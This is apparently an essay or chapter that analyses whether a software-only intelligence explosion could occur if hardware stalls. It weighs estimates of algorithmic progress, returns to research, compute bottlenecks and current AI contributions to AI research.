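Sandberg's summary of their argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so the speed of an intelligence explosion will be limited by how fast they can add machines. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When someone finds them, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once, or a few very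 fast ones. Sandberg calls this surplus a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) likewise expected that software-limited AI might run far faster than human thought from the start.

Sandberg suspected that software was the obstacle. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He thought that good ideas come in sequence, and that 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten years.

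He concluded that an early singularity would be fairly gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and gradual. But his argument assumes that computers keep improving in the meantime. If hardware stalls, the overhang stops growing, and a late, gradual singularity becomes possible.

AI has developed in a way that fits neither case well. Developers train leading models on the largest machines they can afford, but running a model takes far less computing than training it. A machine that finished a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known one, in three months would have averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A copy of the model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the same machine could run about 600,000 copies once training ended, or perhaps half that many, because chips usually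 do fewer useful operations a second when writing text. This overhang appears whether or not chips improve.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a method needs to reach a given result. Chess programs have improved greatly in this respect. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, found that the modern program Stockfish reaches the same strength on an ordinary PC from 1994. For the same quality of play, modern algorithms need about a hundredth of the computing that older ones did. Chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines, and Hippke expects old computers to have too little memory for many other problems.

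Estimates of efficiency gains in training language models vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a nearly threefold gain each year. More recent estimates, which also count improvements made after the main training run, go higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold.

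Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce training compute vary widely, partly because few models can be compared cleanly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for new models that matched older ones with less training compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". A steadier measure is the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut that compute 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

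Even the lower estimates of algorithmic progress exceed the rate at which chips improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate annual gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment in computing and threefold from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for nearly half of the combined gain.

But software progress may depend on hardware more than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much computation individual inventions save at different scales. In small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. In the largest runs, they improved by a factor of thousands. Most of that gain, 72% on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, with transformers, which process a whole passage at once. Most of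 the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

Transformers brought little advantage until developers had big enough computers, which supports Vinding's view that software improved largely because hardware did. However, if chips stopped improving, developers would still have today's machines, which are far larger than those of 2012. A new design that worked better on today's machines would still bring its full benefit. Developers would lose the extra benefit that existing designs bring as machines grow. If most progress comes from rare inventions like the transformer, it may be much less regular than the averages imply.

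### The falling price of a given score

The cost of using a trained model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The analysis covers five tests of mathematics, science and game-playing since 2023. For each score, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted both the number of tokens a model used and the price of each token, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

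In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

Part of the fall in cost comes from competition. The first company to reach a given test score can charge extra until rivals catch up, which may be why the cost falls by 66% in the first quarter but by only 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Some companies may also sell below cost, and developers can train models specifically for well-known tests.

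*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate better algorithms from better hardware. That study used the prices of open models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices fairly close to cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes from it an algorithmic gain of 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 1.5 to 6.8). With chips improving about 1.5-fold a year per dollar, Epoch AI's figure breaks down roughly as

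13 ≈ 1.5 (chips) × 3.2 (algorithms) × 2.7 (everything else).

The last factor covers profit margins, more efficient serving and differences between the two studies. Chips and algorithms together account for a 4.8-fold improvement a year, almost the same as the rate at which the price of reaching older scores falls. So the underlying technology has probably improved about fivefold a year, and about three quarters of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from software.

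Similar progress is visible on a single machine. The best open models that run on one consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. This shows that existing abilities soon need much less hardware. It doesn't show that developers could have created those abilities without large machines, and the cost of training a leading model has kept rising. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes this contrast and adds that falling prices don't prove an equal fall in production costs.

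### The feedback loop

If AI systems can do the research that improves AI software, each improvement lets the same chips do more research. Whether this feedback accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose *r* is 1.2. Efficiency doubles each time the total effort so far grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2) ≈ 1.78, so each doubling takes 78% more work than the last. But a doubling of efficiency also means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The time for the next doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

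2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This is 0.89 for *r* = 1.2, so progress speeds up, and 1.19 for *r* = 0.8, so progress slows down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is *r* = 1.

Tadepalli lists several estimates of *r*. Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The table adds the time a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took six months and AI did all the research.

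| Evidence | r | Range | Next doubling takes | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 4.1 years |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 1.7 years |

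The central estimates are mostly above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1, so the data do not show whether the loop would accelerate. That may not matter much for a singularity this century, because even at *r* = 0.8 a thousandfold gain would take only about 12 years. The difficult assumptions are that AI can do all the research and that software has ten more doublings left.

On this measure, software is much harder to improve than chips, where each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last, an *r* of about 5. But software improvements can be used without first building a factory.

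Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can do all the research and instead models it as doing a growing share of the tasks. For progress to speed up, AI must use less computing per task, or developers will spread a fixed supply of computing over more and more tasks. AI must also learn new tasks quickly, or the tasks left to people will slow the rest of the research.

Tadepalli measured how quickly AI learns new tasks by using METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling would automate about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. That is probably fast enough, while efficiency, with an *r* of 1.07, is barely fast enough.

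Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, because the data are too weak. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI gets more efficient. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

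### Whether experiments need more chips

A researcher with an idea for a better AI model usually has to train a model to test it. With a fixed number of chips, extra AI researchers might soon be waiting to run their experiments. In that case, hardware stagnation would still count against a singularity, because software could not keep improving quickly unless the supply of computing grew too.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what more of the other can do. If computing and researchers start out equally important, a fixed supply of computing limits the pace of research to

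maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ)),

no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

| σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.87 | 100-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Epoch AI has pointed out that one estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, it could become only about six times as fast as it is now. Suppose that *r* is 1.2 and that software efficiency now triples every year. At six times the current speed, the next doubling of efficiency would take between five and six weeks. But additional researchers would no longer help, so each doubling would take 78% longer than the one before. Efficiency would rise 32-fold in a little over two years, and the next 32-fold gain would take about 40 years.

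Tom Davidson answered this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that the estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He adds that the estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

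Davidson also argues that progress depends on the number of experiments, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell greatly over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

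This is a good answer to the claim that only the largest experiments count. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because the total computing available for research was growing very fast during that decade. Computing has grown throughout the period of modern AI, so there is no record of what happens to algorithms when it stops.

His other main argument is that a sixfold limit is too low. With unlimited superhuman researchers, a company could design better experiments, stop the bad ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every program it runs. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case computing would not hold back the early stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year. He presents these estimates as tentative judgements, informed by conversations with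 AI researchers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. They collected data on staff, wages, computing use and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, one can probably replace the other.

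The first version of the model counts all the computing used for research and gives σ = 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are good substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so fast. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers is no use without more experiments.

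Neither result deserves much confidence. No company published how much computing it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went into training. By another estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The exact ratio matters little if it stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. The second is especially doubtful because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, their assumption fixes the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs that version is supposed to compare.

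The value of σ strongly affects how sudden a singularity could be. If σ is well below 1, a software explosion would end quickly unless the supply of chips and electricity kept growing.

### Linear gains and hard problems

Dettmers, who thinks AI accelerators have stopped improving, also rejects the feedback loop. He thinks steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and that this would be true even for a superintelligence, which could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not keep extending its limits. He considers the transformer close to the physical optimum, so a smarter designer would have little left to improve.

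His rule describes AI benchmarks fairly well. Each doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's general capabilities index. However, the feedback loop produces exponential growth in one resource, the amount of AI research that existing chips can do. Linear gains on an index are enough to sustain that growth if each point makes AI sufficiently better at research. Dettmers's claim about the transformer is more relevant, because the loop would have to stop if there were nothing left to improve. But he supports the claim with a general argument about moving data, and the cost of a given result was still falling fast in 2026.

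The writer Ramez Naam based a similar argument on computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems get harder as they get bigger. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The arithmetic doesn't quite work. By the same rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have built an AI with an intelligence of 1. If the team did build an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI could build one of about 2.8 in the same time, the next would reach 3.4, and the series would level off at 4. It levels off only because every designer gets the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If each one builds on the work already done, the total effort needed still grows with the square of intelligence, but intelligence rises at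 a steady rate, without exploding or levelling off. This is the case of *r* = 0.5.

The essayist Gwern attacks the argument more broadly in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Results about complexity usually concern perfect answers to the worst possible cases, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is famously hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Chess and Go are also hard in this formal sense, and computers beat the best people at both.

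Gwern adds that complexity theory ignores constant factors. One program can run a thousand times faster than another even if both slow down equally steeply as a problem grows. An AI could also use more hardware, and a small advantage can decide a contest or build up over time. These points show that complexity theory does not rule out a singularity, but only measurement can show whether the returns to research are high enough to produce one.

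### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much their models help with research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% at most.

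These figures probably overstate how much faster research has become. If engineers spend half their time writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast, they finish their work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the companies have published no comparable trial of their own researchers. In METR's later survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

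Tests of AI research skills have also had mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show models generally outperforming people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but failing most problems that involve complex debugging. Anthropic has also divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain for people.

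AI has found better algorithms on its own, though some of the gains are tiny. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, ordinary progress produces a gain of that size in about three days. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications instead of 49, a saving of 2%.

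Many small gains can add up, but Cunningham and colleagues expect some of them to run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, a perfect version would be only twice as fast. AI is also likely to help most with changes it can test quickly, such as making code run faster, and less with new model designs that need long experiments. Progress could therefore speed up for a while and then be held back by whatever AI can't yet improve.

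Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close the whole feedback loop is to sustaining itself. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI research twice as productive. Since a doubling adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index, each point has to raise productivity by about 15%. From the gains that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would make research only about 1.5 times as productive, too little to keep progress accelerating on fixed hardware.

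However, they think the figure has been rising, and the estimate is rough. At 9% a point, the loop would sustain itself if *r* were above about 1.7, and the estimate for training language models is 1.89. But the 9% could just as easily be too high, because it comes from what engineers say about their own productivity.

In the wider loop that Alexander described, AI creates wealth that pays for more AI. This loop does not need software to improve by itself, and it supplies the computing power that experiments require. It is slower because it depends on factories, power plants and investors, and a lasting stall in hardware would weaken it directly.
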